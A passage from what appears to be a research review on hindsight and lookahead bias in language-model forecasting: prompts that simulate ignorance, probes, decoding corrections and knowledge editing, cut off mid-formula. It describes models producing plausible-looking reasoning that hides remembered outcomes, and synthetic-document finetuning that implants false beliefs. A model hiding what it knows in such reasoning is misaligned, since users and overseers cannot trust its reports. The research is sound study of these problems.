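People in a memory experiment can sometimes recall what they said, but a model normally can't, because answering a question does not change its weights. Even if the October version gave thousands of users a forecast, the January model is in the position of Fischhoff's students, who had to work out what they would have thought. The exceptions are when the developer trains on the transcript or someone puts the old forecast in the prompt.

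If the prompt contains a reliable log, the standard deviation is zero. Dorst and his critics would then agree that the model should answer 70%, and that any shift is an error.

The critics' position implies that a model without a log should work out a forecast from October's evidence and ignore the result. On Dorst's view, it should then adjust that forecast slightly towards the result. The size of the adjustment depends on how well the model can predict its earlier forecast. One rough guide is how much a model's forecasts vary when nothing has changed. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran a forecasting system based on GPT-5.4 five times on each of 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The standard deviation per question averaged 4.1 percentage points, which would justify a rise of only about a quarter of a percentage point from 70%.

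That figure is probably too low for the January model, whose weights have changed and which may lack information about the prompt or articles its October version was given. But some of the variation between runs is random noise unrelated to the event, so the outcome is no evidence about that part. A better figure would come from having the January model predict the October version's forecasts on questions whose outcomes it has not learned. If its predictions were typically off by 20 points, an answer of about 76% would be defensible. Its errors would have to be much larger to justify 93%.

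Hedden's argument allows a model to shift more towards the known outcome when the question is what the October evidence supported. If the model has only some of the October polls, it can legitimately treat the victory as a hint about the others. Hedden suggests that hiding outcomes from jurors may make their judgments less accurate. If the model has the complete record, its only reason to use the outcome is that it is unsure how to weigh that record, and the same formula limits how far it should shift.

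A small shift is hard to classify from one answer, since either leaked knowledge or sound inference can turn 70% into 71%. Giving the model a log of its old forecast should help distinguish them. A model that uses the outcome only as a clue to that forecast has no reason to shift once it has the log, so any shift that remains is an error. Without a log, researchers could tell the model randomly assigned outcomes, as Fischhoff did with his students, and measure how far its answers move.

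## Can a model that knows the outcome report the earlier probability when asked?

The simplest way to recover the October forecast is to tell the January model that it is October and that it must ignore anything it learned later. Researchers call this *simulated ignorance*, in contrast to *true ignorance*, the state of a model whose training ended before anyone knew the outcome. If simulated ignorance worked, developers could test forecasting models on decades of past events, and a user who asked about the candidate's chances in October would get an answer of about 70%.

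Almost all the tests concern outcomes that models learned in pretraining, and researchers rarely have a record of what the same model would have forecast before it learned them. They have mostly looked for answers that are too accurate for a model that doesn't know what happened.

### Answers nobody could have given at the time

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, used unpredictable events. They showed Meta's Llama 2 70B the opening of 1,000 company earnings calls from September to November 2019 and told it to predict each company's risks for 2020 using only information up to the call. The model mentioned COVID-19, a name that did not exist yet, in 6.8% of its answers, compared with 12.2% when it was not told to use only earlier information. The instruction therefore prevented a little under half of these obvious leaks.

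Other leaks are harder to spot. The model mentioned a pandemic, a disease outbreak or supply chains in 26.6% of its answers about 2020, compared with 19.7% when it predicted risks for 2019 from calls a year earlier. A careful analyst could have warned about supply chains in 2019, so no single answer of this kind proves that the model used later information, and only the higher frequency suggests that it did.

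The second test by Sarkar and Vafa resembles the election case. They gave the model biographies of the two main candidates in each of 732 US House races between 2014 and 2022, and told it to use only information from before election day. In races won by between 0.5% and 2%, it still named the winner 70% to 80% of the time. Political scientists commonly treat races this close as unpredictable, so a forecaster using only information from before election day should have been right about half the time.

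This shows that the model used later knowledge, but it is weaker evidence on whether a better instruction could have prevented that. For the election test, Sarkar and Vafa used the base version of Llama 2, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The biographies came from the website Ballotpedia, and any that its editors updated after the election could have revealed the result.

### How much an instruction helps

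Li and colleagues tested nine newer models on 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. About 200 of the questions had resolved before April 2024, the earliest of the models' cutoffs, and the other 276 resolved after January 2025, the latest cutoff. Each model answered every question three times under each of four prompts. Two of the prompts asked for written reasoning and two did not. One prompt in each pair also told the model to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023.

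With that instruction, the earlier questions test simulated ignorance and the later ones test true ignorance. Li and colleagues subtracted the average Brier score on the earlier questions from the average on the later ones. The instruction closed 48% of the gap that existed without it. If it had worked fully, the two averages would have been about the same.

The result varied greatly by subject. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions, leaving a difference of 0.010, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, leaving 0.111. Li and colleagues suggest that the outcomes of heavily reported events are harder to suppress because they appear so often in the training data. Elections are both political and heavily reported, so they are close to the worst case for this method.

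Asking for written reasoning did not solve the problem. Without the cutoff instruction, reasoning made the models worse on the earlier questions and better on the later ones, perhaps because models that answer immediately can recall the result. With the instruction, the gap changed little, from 0.064 to 0.067 for the six ordinary models and from 0.086 to 0.097 for the three reasoning models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1).

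The reasoning models' larger gap is surprising because they forecast better than the others on questions they had not seen. Their scores on the earlier questions must have been even better. But a difference of about 0.02 between three models and six others could easily depend on which models the researchers chose.

The written reasoning rarely showed the leak. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check the reasoning for references to anything after the pretended cutoff, and it found none in 98.8% of the reasoning models' answers and 98.2% of the other models'. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of a sample of 36.

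Some leaks were obvious. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments, which came after the pretended cutoff. More often the reasoning looked acceptable. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested 10% to 20% as a rough starting point for the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the start of 2024, then settled on 4%. Its explanation doesn't show whether the lower figure came from knowledge that there was no ceasefire or from good reasons to go below that range.

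### Whether the later questions were harder

The gap could also arise because the later questions were harder. To check this, Li and colleagues looked at Metaculus users' forecasts from the first two weeks after each question opened. These scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones. The difference of 0.011 is only about 15% of the average gap that remained after the instruction.

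The paper compares the human difference with a gap of 0.13 for the models, which makes the contrast look larger. That appears to be the gap without the instruction. With the instruction, the average gap was about 0.07, and if that is 52% of the original gap, the original was about 0.14.

The human check also doesn't account for how far ahead the models had to forecast. People forecasting in 2025 had read the news from 2025, but the models were told to use only what was known by January 2023. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would be forecasting at most about 15 months ahead on the earlier questions and more than two years ahead on the later ones, so it could do worse on the later questions even without leakage.

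Comparing two models avoids this problem. GPT-5.1 has a stated cutoff of September 2024, so it could not have learned the outcomes of questions that resolved from October to December 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a later cutoff and could have learned most of them. Both models were given the same instruction to stop at January 2023.

| Brier score (lower is better) | Late-2024 questions | Questions neither model had seen |
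| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.204 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.136 | 0.23 |

GPT-5.1 did about equally well on both sets. DeepSeek-V3.2 was slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that were new to both models, but much better on the late-2024 questions. Neither difficulty nor distance from January 2023 easily explains this. Each model's error also jumped at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

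This is good evidence of leakage, although the first comparison uses only one pair of models. Li and colleagues also give DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff as both December 2024 and January 2025. If the earlier date is right, the model had not seen some of the late-2024 outcomes, and its advantage on the ones it had seen was larger than its average advantage. The main split between seen and unseen questions has a similar flaw. One question classed as unseen was about whether an Israel–Lebanon ceasefire would happen by 1 January 2025, but the ceasefire began in November 2024, before the stated cutoffs of four of the models. Such mistakes would make the measured gap too small.

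Zhang and Stadie's formula gives a rough estimate of how such a leak would change the election forecast. Comparing DeepSeek-V3.2's 0.136 with GPT-5.1's 0.204 implies that the leaked information had a weight of about 0.18, and comparing it with DeepSeek-V3.2's own score on unseen questions implies about 0.23. With those weights, the leak would move a 70% forecast to 75% to 77% if the candidate won and to 54% to 57% if the candidate lost.

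The prompt limited the forecast to knowledge from before 2023, which rules out any use of the result. Without that restriction, a shift of that size would be reasonable for a model that could estimate its earlier forecast only to within about 20 points and used the result as a clue to that forecast.

### Why reasoning helps on one test and not on another

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* seems to contradict these results, because the reasoning models did much better than the others on its hardest questions. It included direct questions about changed facts, indirect questions about events that a later event had altered, and 303 questions about what words mean. For example, a model told to pretend its cutoff is around 2010 should describe "TikTok" as the sound of a clock, not a video app. Three non-reasoning models succeeded on about 70% of the word questions.

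The indirect questions, such as the one about the Tokyo Olympics, were the hardest. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70% of them, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on 48% to 53%, and DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company as R1, on only 13% to 15%.

Reasoning helps with the Olympics because the model can work out the right answer just by leaving out the pandemic and adding four years to the date of the previous Games, 2016. A model that writes out these steps is less likely to give the date it remembers.

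The questions Li and colleagues used have no such solution. A question about a ceasefire contains nothing that shows what probability the model would have given without knowing the result. The model has to judge which precedents matter and how much, and knowing the result can influence each judgment without appearing in the text. Longer reasoning involves more of these judgments.

The two studies also measure success differently. In the tests on facts and altered events, the model chose between two answers and succeeded if it switched when the instruction was added. Suppose an event happened, an honest forecast would have been 30%, and the model gives 95% without the instruction and 45% with it. Its preferred answer switches from yes to no, which counts as a complete success in those tests. But its squared error with the instruction is 0.30, compared with 0.49 for the honest forecast, so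 a large part of the leak remains by the measure that Li and colleagues use.

The standard for word meanings was also lenient. An answer counted as a success if it was even slightly closer to the old meaning than the model's original answer. A description of TikTok that mentioned clocks but was still mainly about the app could pass.

So DeepSeek-R1, which was tested in both studies, can succeed at the first task and still leak knowledge of the outcome on the second. The second task is more relevant to someone who wants October's probability, because answers of 93% and 70% both pick the same winner.

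Li and colleagues also suggest that the gap may be larger for reasoning models because their training rewards correct answers as well as orderly reasoning. These models may therefore learn to reach a remembered answer through reasoning that looks acceptable. The researchers did not compare models before and after such training, and the reasoning models may also simply remember more outcomes.

### What a date brings back

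If a model's training text ties facts to dates, stating the date might work better than telling the model what to ignore. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tests the effect of a date on its own. It gives a model a monthly snapshot of the US economy, containing only figures already published at the time, and asks for eight trading hypotheses, each with a predicted direction. The snapshots cover 2005 to mid-2026.

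Each snapshot comes in four versions. One includes the date and other details that might identify the period, one includes only the date, and one has neither. The fourth has a false date, shifted by five and a half years, so figures from another period may be dated late 2008.

Jia then measured how much more often a model predicted a fall for 11 crisis months than for 36 calm ones. The crisis months were from the 2008–09 financial crisis, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and the market decline of 2022. If the economic figures alone drove the predictions, adding the date would not change this difference, and with false dates the pessimism would follow the real figures rather than the date.

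For most recent models, the date mattered a great deal. It significantly increased the difference in all six models from 2026 and in four of the five from 2025, but in none of the three models from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. A false date also moved the pessimism to the months it named. Five of the 15 models illustrate the range:

| Model | Effect of adding the date (points) | Effect of a false date (points) | Year identified from undated figures | Market direction recalled correctly |
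| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +38.3 | +49.5 | 20% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | +21.5 | +16.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +19.3 | +18.1 | 9% | 72% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +6.3 | +1.6 | 18% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.7 | +0.8 | 18% | 68% |

For the last two models, neither effect was distinguishable from zero.

These effects might come from remembering what the market did next, or from remembering what the period was like. The last column, from a separate test adapted from *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, casts doubt on the first explanation. In that test, the model got only a date and had to say which way the market had moved. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally accurate, yet only Claude showed these effects of dates. Some of that accuracy may not come from memory, since markets mostly rose over these years and a model that usually answered "up"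 would also beat chance.

Jia also compared individual months in four models and found that months whose outcomes a model recalled readily made it more pessimistic only if they were also crisis months. The models' answers support this reading. In the models most affected by false dates, 86% to 100% of answers mentioned the false year, and many referred to events from that time. Dates after a model's cutoff, for which it had no events to recall, changed the overall share of pessimistic predictions by at most about seven percentage points.

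A model that becomes gloomier after reading the date October 2008 may be reproducing how people felt at the time, as the work on dated text would predict. A major bank had failed by then and newspapers were full of alarm, so someone writing that month would also have been pessimistic. But the model may instead be using hindsight, drawing on later accounts of how bad the crisis became. Jia's test cannot distinguish the two explanations, because most of its crisis months fall after the trouble had begun. Dates shortly before a crisis would help distinguish them, since contemporary writing was calmer than later histories.

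Removing the date doesn't solve the problem either. GPT-5.5 identified the right year from undated figures every time for months that preceded its cutoff, so it could still use what it remembered. The measured effect of adding a date may therefore understate how much such a model knows.

The exact effect sizes are uncertain. When Jia ran Qwen3.6-27B at a higher numerical precision, with the same underlying weights, the effect of adding the date fell from 19.3 to 5.6 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect of a false date held up better, at 15.4 points. A smaller test on Treasury yields found date effects in all three models. Both tests record only predicted directions, so they do not show how dates affect a stated probability.

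### Better answers without more confidence

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found that checking whether a model is more confident about events in its training data would miss some cases of outcome knowledge. Douven asked 15 models for probabilities on questions from the prediction market Manifold. The prompt included a date for interpreting each question and an instruction to rely on training knowledge. It did not include an instruction to ignore outcomes, so the answers are closer to current beliefs than to retrospective estimates.

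All 11 models with enough questions from before their cutoffs were more accurate on those questions than on later ones. Gemini Pro picked the right side of 50% on 74.7% of the earlier questions and 54.5% of the later ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 69.9% and 44.2%. Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash also gave significantly more extreme probabilities on the earlier questions, but the Anthropic models did not.

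Douven suggests that calibration training discouraged the Anthropic models from expressing overconfidence even when they knew the outcome. If so, their knowledge would move answers to the right side of 50% without pushing them towards 0 or 100%. For example, a model might say 60% for an event that happened when it would otherwise have said 40%. Both answers are equally far from 50%, so the 60% would look just as cautious, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that the model knew the outcome.

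The difference between the companies is less certain than the gain in accuracy. Each Anthropic model had only 50 to 55 questions from after its cutoff, compared with more than 110 for the Gemini models, so a real increase in confidence would have been harder to detect. The companies' models also had different cutoffs, so their sets of "earlier" questions were not the same. Douven did not compare models with and without calibration training.

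A model that had learned every outcome before its cutoff should be right nearly every time, and none of these models came close to that accuracy. So in all these studies, a model may not know the outcome of an event that happened before its cutoff. Its training data may barely mention the event, or the model may fail to connect the question with the text it was trained on.

Stated cutoffs are also a poor guide to which outcomes a model has learned. Jia estimated the last month whose market outcome each model would recall, and for two Gemini 2.5 models that month was seven to eight months before the official cutoff. Douven's main results held when every cutoff was moved by one month, but that is a much smaller error than the one Jia found. Averages over questions from before a stated cutoff therefore mix outcomes that a model has learned well with others it has never learned. These averages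 probably understate the shift for an event as heavily reported as an election.

### Comparing a model with its own forecast

None of the studies of outcomes learned in pretraining recorded the tested model's own forecast from before it learned the outcome. They show that later knowledge improves a model's answers, but not how much that knowledge changed a particular answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by putting the outcome in the prompt, because they can then compare the same model's answers with and without it.

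Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, ran a test of this kind on 20 models. A model reads a description of a quantity and of how independent evaluators judged it, then estimates the evaluators' figure. In a second version, it also learns the true value, which the evaluators did not know. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when learning the true value moves the estimate towards it. All 20 models had positive scores, averaging 0.33, while random answers scored 0.01. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored lowest (0.12) and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored highest (0.53).

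Part of this shift may be sound reasoning. The evaluators probably knew something about the quantity, so its true value is a clue to what they estimated, just as the brother's opinion was a clue in Dorst's broccoli example. The test also involves other people's judgments, and a model's estimate of its own earlier forecast might shift differently.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested something closer to the election case. A model read 90 descriptions of everyday situations, each with two possible consequences, and gave the probability of each consequence. In separate conversations, it was told that one of them had happened and estimated how likely that consequence would have seemed from the situation alone. The design resembles Fischhoff's because each consequence was reported as the outcome in some conversations, but it also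 recorded the model's own forecast.

When the prompt told the models to set the outcome aside, the usual hindsight shift did not appear. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two reasoning settings all gave the reported outcomes slightly lower average probabilities than in their forecasts. The statistical upper bounds on these average shifts ranged from −0.3 to −2.4 points. When the prompt dropped the instruction but still asked about the past, Claude's answers rose by 3.9 points on average and those of Gemini at the higher setting by 0.9.

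The models may have overcorrected for the outcome, although Jhang does not identify a cause. The situations come from a public dataset that the models may have seen in training, and changes in the question's wording could also affect their answers. Still, the results suggest that recent models can answer a question about an earlier probability without simply shifting their estimates towards the outcome.

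Reporting the earlier probability may be much easier when the outcome is in the prompt than when the model learned it in training. With the outcome in the prompt, the model can leave that one sentence out of its reasoning, and its weights are the same as when it made the forecast. The January model was trained on many articles about the victory, which may also have changed how it interprets the October polls. An instruction to ignore the result does not specify how to undo that change.

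## Is the earlier estimate still stored in the model?

Even if no prompt gets the January model to produce October's 70% estimate, the model may still contain everything it needs to do so. This is harder to check for a forecast than for a fact, because a researcher would have to find the knowledge behind the forecast and also show that the model still gives that knowledge the same weight. The available experiments mostly test how models forget facts, whether models store information about when they learned them, and what happens when researchers suppress or overwrite them.

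### Facts that disappear and come back

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on two sets of invented biographies, then finetuned it only on biographies of new people. When the new biographies overlapped with the second set but not the first, the model's recall of the first set collapsed. As the same training continued, recall partly recovered, then slowly and permanently declined. The model never saw the first set again, so the recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the collapse.

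Their explanation concerns the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. In a simplified model, training on new facts changes the activations h for an old fact at a rate of roughly

−c × δ,

where c is how much the questions about different people have in common and δ is the average error signal from the new facts. Nothing in this expression depends on the particular old fact. Training therefore pushes the activations for all the old facts in the same direction, towards the kind of answer that is common among the new ones. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the model reads the wrong answer from them. Once it has learned the new facts, the shared shift gets in their way too, and further training reverses it.

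Subtracting the shared shift eliminated the collapse in the transformer. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts. The slow decline afterwards happens because changes specific to each fact accumulate, so subtracting the shared shift helps less and less. Recall in the pretrained model came back on its own only when the new subjects contained no clues to their answers. Election news is full of such clues, so continued training on it may not restore old knowledge in the same way.

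O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, found that a model kept traces of facts it could no longer use. They taught Qwen3-4B 20 invented facts one after another. When they taught each fact by repeating one statement, the model ended up failing every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases. In those cases, the statement of the fact still kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned it. Over two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later. A model that gives the election result when asked for the October forecast makes a similar mistake.

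O'Neill and colleagues caution that they did not show that anyone could recover the forgotten facts. The damage also depended on how they taught the later facts. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, the model still answered 46% of questions about earlier facts correctly at the end, compared with 1% when they repeated one statement. Real news coverage of a victory is varied, so it may do less damage to knowledge from October than a repeated sentence. Targeted edits to a model's weights can also leave the original fact in place. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one set of changes to the edited weights reversed over 70% of the edits it had not been fitted to.

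Unlike these facts, a forecast has no single right answer. A model could reproduce every October poll correctly and still forecast 85% because it gives polls more weight than it used to.

### Traces of when the model learned something

If a model stored a record of when it learned each fact, it could perhaps separate what it had learned by October from what it learned in November. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, looked for such a record. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with made-up aliases, so the model could not recognise them from pretraining, and divided the people into six groups. They then finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about each group in turn.

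They looked for traces of this order with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that multiply each number in a model's activations by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. Researchers choose the weights using labelled examples and test the probe on new ones. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it.

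A probe could tell aliases in the first group from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, even on aliases not used to fit it. Neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart. In a version with two groups, Krasheninnikov and colleagues also finetuned the model to say which stage an alias came from. It was right 79.8% of the time on new aliases, compared with 50% for guessing.

The trace mainly reflects how recently the model was trained on each group. Training it again on an old group moved that group to the "most recent" end of the scale. Thirty further passes over all six groups mixed together reduced the probe's accuracy to about 63% but did not erase the trace.

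The election case is harder because the same candidate appears in both the October and the November articles. In a separate test closer to this situation, every person appeared in both stages, but with different questions in each, and a probe had to identify the stage in which the model had seen a particular question. The probe was only about 60% accurate, and the trace disappeared after mixed training. Probes also found no trace when the model had trained on all the groups mixed together from the start. Developers usually shuffle pretraining text, so outcomes learned in pretraining may have left no such trace.

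Even a perfect record of when the model learned about the victory would not contain the 70% estimate. The model could use the record to decide what to leave out, but it would still have to work out a forecast from the rest. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test whether models use the trace without special training, and they left the case where later training contradicts what a model learned earlier to future work.

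### Suppressing the outcome while the model answers

Some researchers try to cancel the outcome's influence as the model writes its answer, instead of searching for the old forecast. At each step, the model scores every possible next word, and words with higher scores are more likely to appear. Changing the scores changes the answer without changing the weights.

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, developed a method of this kind, called FinCAD, for testing trading models on past data. It works in four steps:

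1. An automatic search finds the instruction that best brings out the model's memory of stock prices. It tries different instructions on stocks and dates from 2005 to 2015, without supplying any financial data, and keeps the one that most often leads the model to say correctly whether the price rose or fell.
2. For each trading decision, the model processes two inputs. One has the stock's name, the date and the financial data for the decision. The other has the name, the date and the memory instruction, but no data.
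3. At every word, FinCAD combines the two sets of scores as (1 + α) × (score with data) − α × (score from memory). This makes words that the memory input favours less likely. FinCAD adds the chosen word to both inputs and repeats the process.
4. The strength α varies with the stock and date. The model completes a sentence about whether the stock went up or down after the date. If it is more confident than its average for that stock, α rises, and otherwise α is zero. A stock on which the model is about equally confident at every date gets a low α, since this confidence probably reflects a general opinion of the company.

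On five large stocks between 2010 and 2020, FinCAD reduced the final value of Qwen2.5-14B's portfolios by an average of 45.4%, and of Phi-4-14B's by 19.1%. In 2025, after both models' cutoffs, the average change was +1.8% for Qwen2.5-14B and zero for Phi-4-14B. We would expect this pattern if FinCAD removed memories of what happened. But the 2025 comparison is not a fully independent check, because the researchers used the models' confidence after the cutoff to set the scale of α. For Phi-4-14B, α was zero on every trading day in 2025, so FinCAD had no effect.

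A lower profit also doesn't show that the corrected forecast is the one the model would have made without knowing the outcome. Even before the correction, Qwen earned less on all five stocks than an investor who bought and held them. With Nvidia, buying and holding would have turned $100,000 into about $1.38 million. Qwen reached $1.09 million without FinCAD and $237,000 with it. That drop might mean that Qwen had relied heavily on memory, or that the correction went too far.

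The ranking of models is better evidence. Li, Wang and Ma ranked 11 models by their risk-adjusted returns in 2010–2020 and compared that ranking with the one for 2025. FinCAD raised the average rank correlation from 0.779 to 0.846, while a more forceful instruction to ignore later knowledge lowered it to 0.482 and hiding names lowered it to 0.547. If FinCAD had only made the models worse at random, it would probably have lowered the correlation too. But Li, Wang and Ma ran each model only once per condition, and a better ranking of models does not show that any particular forecast is right.

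Applying the same formula to the election shows why. Suppose the January model has to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate will win. It gives "yes" 93% when it sees October's evidence and 97% from memory alone. The adjusted probability then depends on α:

| Strength α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of "yes" | 93% | 85% | 69% | 48% |

At a strength (α) of about 2, the model gives its October answer. But the probability passes through many other values as α increases, and neither input shows that 70% is the right place to stop. Li, Wang and Ma acknowledge that they have no record of how the models would have behaved without their memories, so they can't check whether α is right for a given decision.

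Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, aim more directly at the missing model. They finetune one small model on material to forget, such as news after a given date, and another on material to keep. At each word, the large model's score becomes

large model's score + α × (score from "keep" model − score from "forget" model).

If the two small models give a word the same score, the large model's score for that word doesn't change. If the "forget" model gives it a much higher score, the word becomes less likely. The method relies on the gap between the small models approximating the gap between the large model and a version of it that was not trained on the material. If the gaps were proportional, some value of α would reproduce that version exactly, but the gaps may not be proportional.

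Merchant and Levy tested this method on Gemma 3 27B, with two 4B models as helpers. They chose 41 takeovers that the large model remembered and the small one mostly did not. They asked which companies the buyer might consider acquiring, as if it were the end of the year before the takeover. The method significantly reduced how often the large model named the real target. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 77.9% to 77.6% or 75.1%, depending on the version. Since the takeover test included only remembered takeovers, it does not compare them with events after the cutoff. It also counts any answer that avoids the real target as an improvement, even if a model without the memory would not have given that answer.

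A fuller version of the work, *Divergence Decoding* (Merchant and Levy, 2026), addresses this second problem using two standard tests for which a model retrained without the unwanted material is available. Across a broad range of settings, the researchers could not statistically distinguish their adjusted models from the retrained ones on a measure of whether a model had forgotten too much or too little. This is the best evidence that adjusting scores can approximate true ignorance. But the tests cover recall of texts and answers to questions, not forecasts, and the researchers knew exactly what the model was supposed to forget. It is much harder to list everything that reveals an election result, because the result also affects later articles about the economy, the parties and the candidate's career.

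Merchant and Levy warn that too much unlearning creates the opposite error. If people at the time gave a recession a 20% chance, a model that has forgotten too much will give it less than 20%. In the unlearning tests, researchers can tell when to stop by comparing the model with the retrained one. Someone trying to recover an old forecast usually has no retrained model, and if they had one, they could get the forecast from it directly.

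Merchant and Levy's experiments with internal features changed predictions about takeovers but did not reliably change those on Kalshi questions. They point out that a model asked to name takeover targets can avoid the real one by choosing any of many plausible companies, whereas a prediction market question has only one historical answer to recover. Some features appeared to reduce hindsight by confusing the model about what period it was in. An answer that shows no sign of the outcome may therefore have little to do with the old forecast.

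Both score-adjusting methods use the January model to produce a new estimate with one influence reduced. That estimate might equal 70%, especially if the model still interprets polls as it did in October, but only a log or a saved copy could confirm that.

### When training contradicts an old belief

A stronger test of whether old beliefs survive is to train a model on text that contradicts them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with *synthetic document finetuning* in *Believe It or Not*. They wrote a detailed description of a world where a false claim was true, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model then produced 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, academic papers and textbooks. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture.

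The researchers measured how deeply the model believed each of 24 such claims. Some tests checked whether the model applied a claim without being reminded of it. The model with the cake belief might have to write code for a smart oven, suggest safety rules for a bakery or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. In other tests, the researchers challenged the belief by telling the model it had just been finetuned on something false and asking what it actually believed. They also had it argue over four turns with another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which pointed out contradictions.

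The models kept most of the implanted beliefs. Telling the model about the finetuning only slightly reduced its belief in them, and longer reasoning made almost no difference in a second model, Qwen3-32B. Claims that contradicted basic science were more fragile. When the researchers put a false claim in the prompt instead of training the model on it, the model often used the claim but gave it up under pressure.

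Slocum and colleagues then trained probes on unrelated general knowledge to tell true statements from false ones, and applied them to the implanted claims. Except for the most absurd claims, the probes usually classified the implanted statement as true and the original one as false. The model had stopped reporting the original statement and, by this measure, also represented it as false.

A more demanding probe gave different results. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and looked for any consistent difference between the false implants and true statements. They detected most of the false implants, but none of those about events after the model's cutoff and only two of the five about recent events before it. Detection does not prove that the model internally represented a claim as false, because the probe may have detected the unusual wording of synthetic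 documents. An election result resembles the undetected claims because it is plausible and later than the October model's training data, so this kind of probe would probably have trouble distinguishing it from what the model learned earlier.

In two cases, a model still had the content of its old beliefs after training but endorsed it only in some contexts or not at all. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Qwen3-32B mentioned 350°F as common advice before settling on 450°F.

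An October forecast may survive training better than these beliefs. A model can't consistently accept both 350°F and 450°F as the usual temperature, so learning one gives it a reason to reject the other. The candidate's victory is compatible with a 70% chance in October, so accepting the result gives the model no logical reason to abandon that estimate, although training may still distort it.

The probe results may also be flawed. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) found that finetuning a finished chat model on synthetic documents can weaken its general ability to tell real things from made-up ones. After such finetuning, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. The gap that truth probes found between real and made-up things fell from 30.0 points to 9.7. A probe that classifies an old belief as false may therefore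 be reading a damaged signal. This is less of a concern for Slocum and colleagues, who put a special tag at the start of each document, because Nutter and colleagues found that such a tag prevented much of the damage.

A newer method makes the old belief easier to track. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained one model on documents about many false facts. They put a tag containing the relevant fact before each document, aiming to make the model believe any new fact put in the tag. They counted a response as belief if it acted on the fact without mentioning where the fact came from. On simple questions about new facts, the belief rate rose from 9% for the original Qwen3-8B to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

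Sutradhar and Roger tested how firmly the model held these beliefs by asking whether it was sure, then telling it that authoritative sources said the opposite. The model abandoned its claim more often than models finetuned on that claim alone. After additional training that rewarded it for not citing the tag, it abandoned the claim less often, but still more often than those models. Abandoning a claim does not by itself show that the old belief has returned, since a model may simply agree with an insistent user.

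Removing the tag gives better evidence that the old belief survives. At the training settings that Sutradhar and Roger chose, the model without the tag was no more likely to assert the false fact than before training, so its weights still held the original belief. But when the false fact was in the tag, they found little sign of that belief in the model's activations. They used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations partway through the network into words that the model is more likely to produce, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words were common when the original model processed a false fact, but almost absent in the trained model.

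A similar readout could miss October's forecast. Even if the January model showed no internal sign of 70% while answering 93%, it might still produce 70% in another context.

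## How inserting a fact changes a model's confidence

Training on months of news changes many things in a model at once, so researchers can't easily tell which changes came from learning that the candidate won. *Knowledge editing* comes closer to isolating that step, because it alters a small part of a model's weights to give a new answer to one question. Some experiments have found that this leaves the model overconfident, which fits the simplest guess, that the new fact overwrites the old one. Several others have found underconfidence.

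### Writing one fact into the weights

Many current methods for editing facts in a model build on ROME, a 2022 method, and on the finding behind it that a few middle layers of the network are mostly responsible for recalling a fact. Each of these layers contains a matrix W that acts roughly like a lookup table. When the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", its activations form a key k, which represents the subject and the relation. Multiplying W by k gives a value v that makes the model more likely to output "Paris".

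To make the model answer "Berlin", the editor looks for a value v₁ that makes "Berlin" likely, then changes W so that the key for this question, k₁, produces v₁. ROME does this by adding

(v₁ − Wk₁)k₁ᵀ / (k₁ · k₁)

to W, where k₁ᵀ is the key written as a row, and the dot means multiplying two keys entry by entry and summing the results. The output for k₁ is then exactly v₁. But the output for any other key k also shifts, by

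(v₁ − Wk₁) × (k₁ · k) / (k₁ · k₁).

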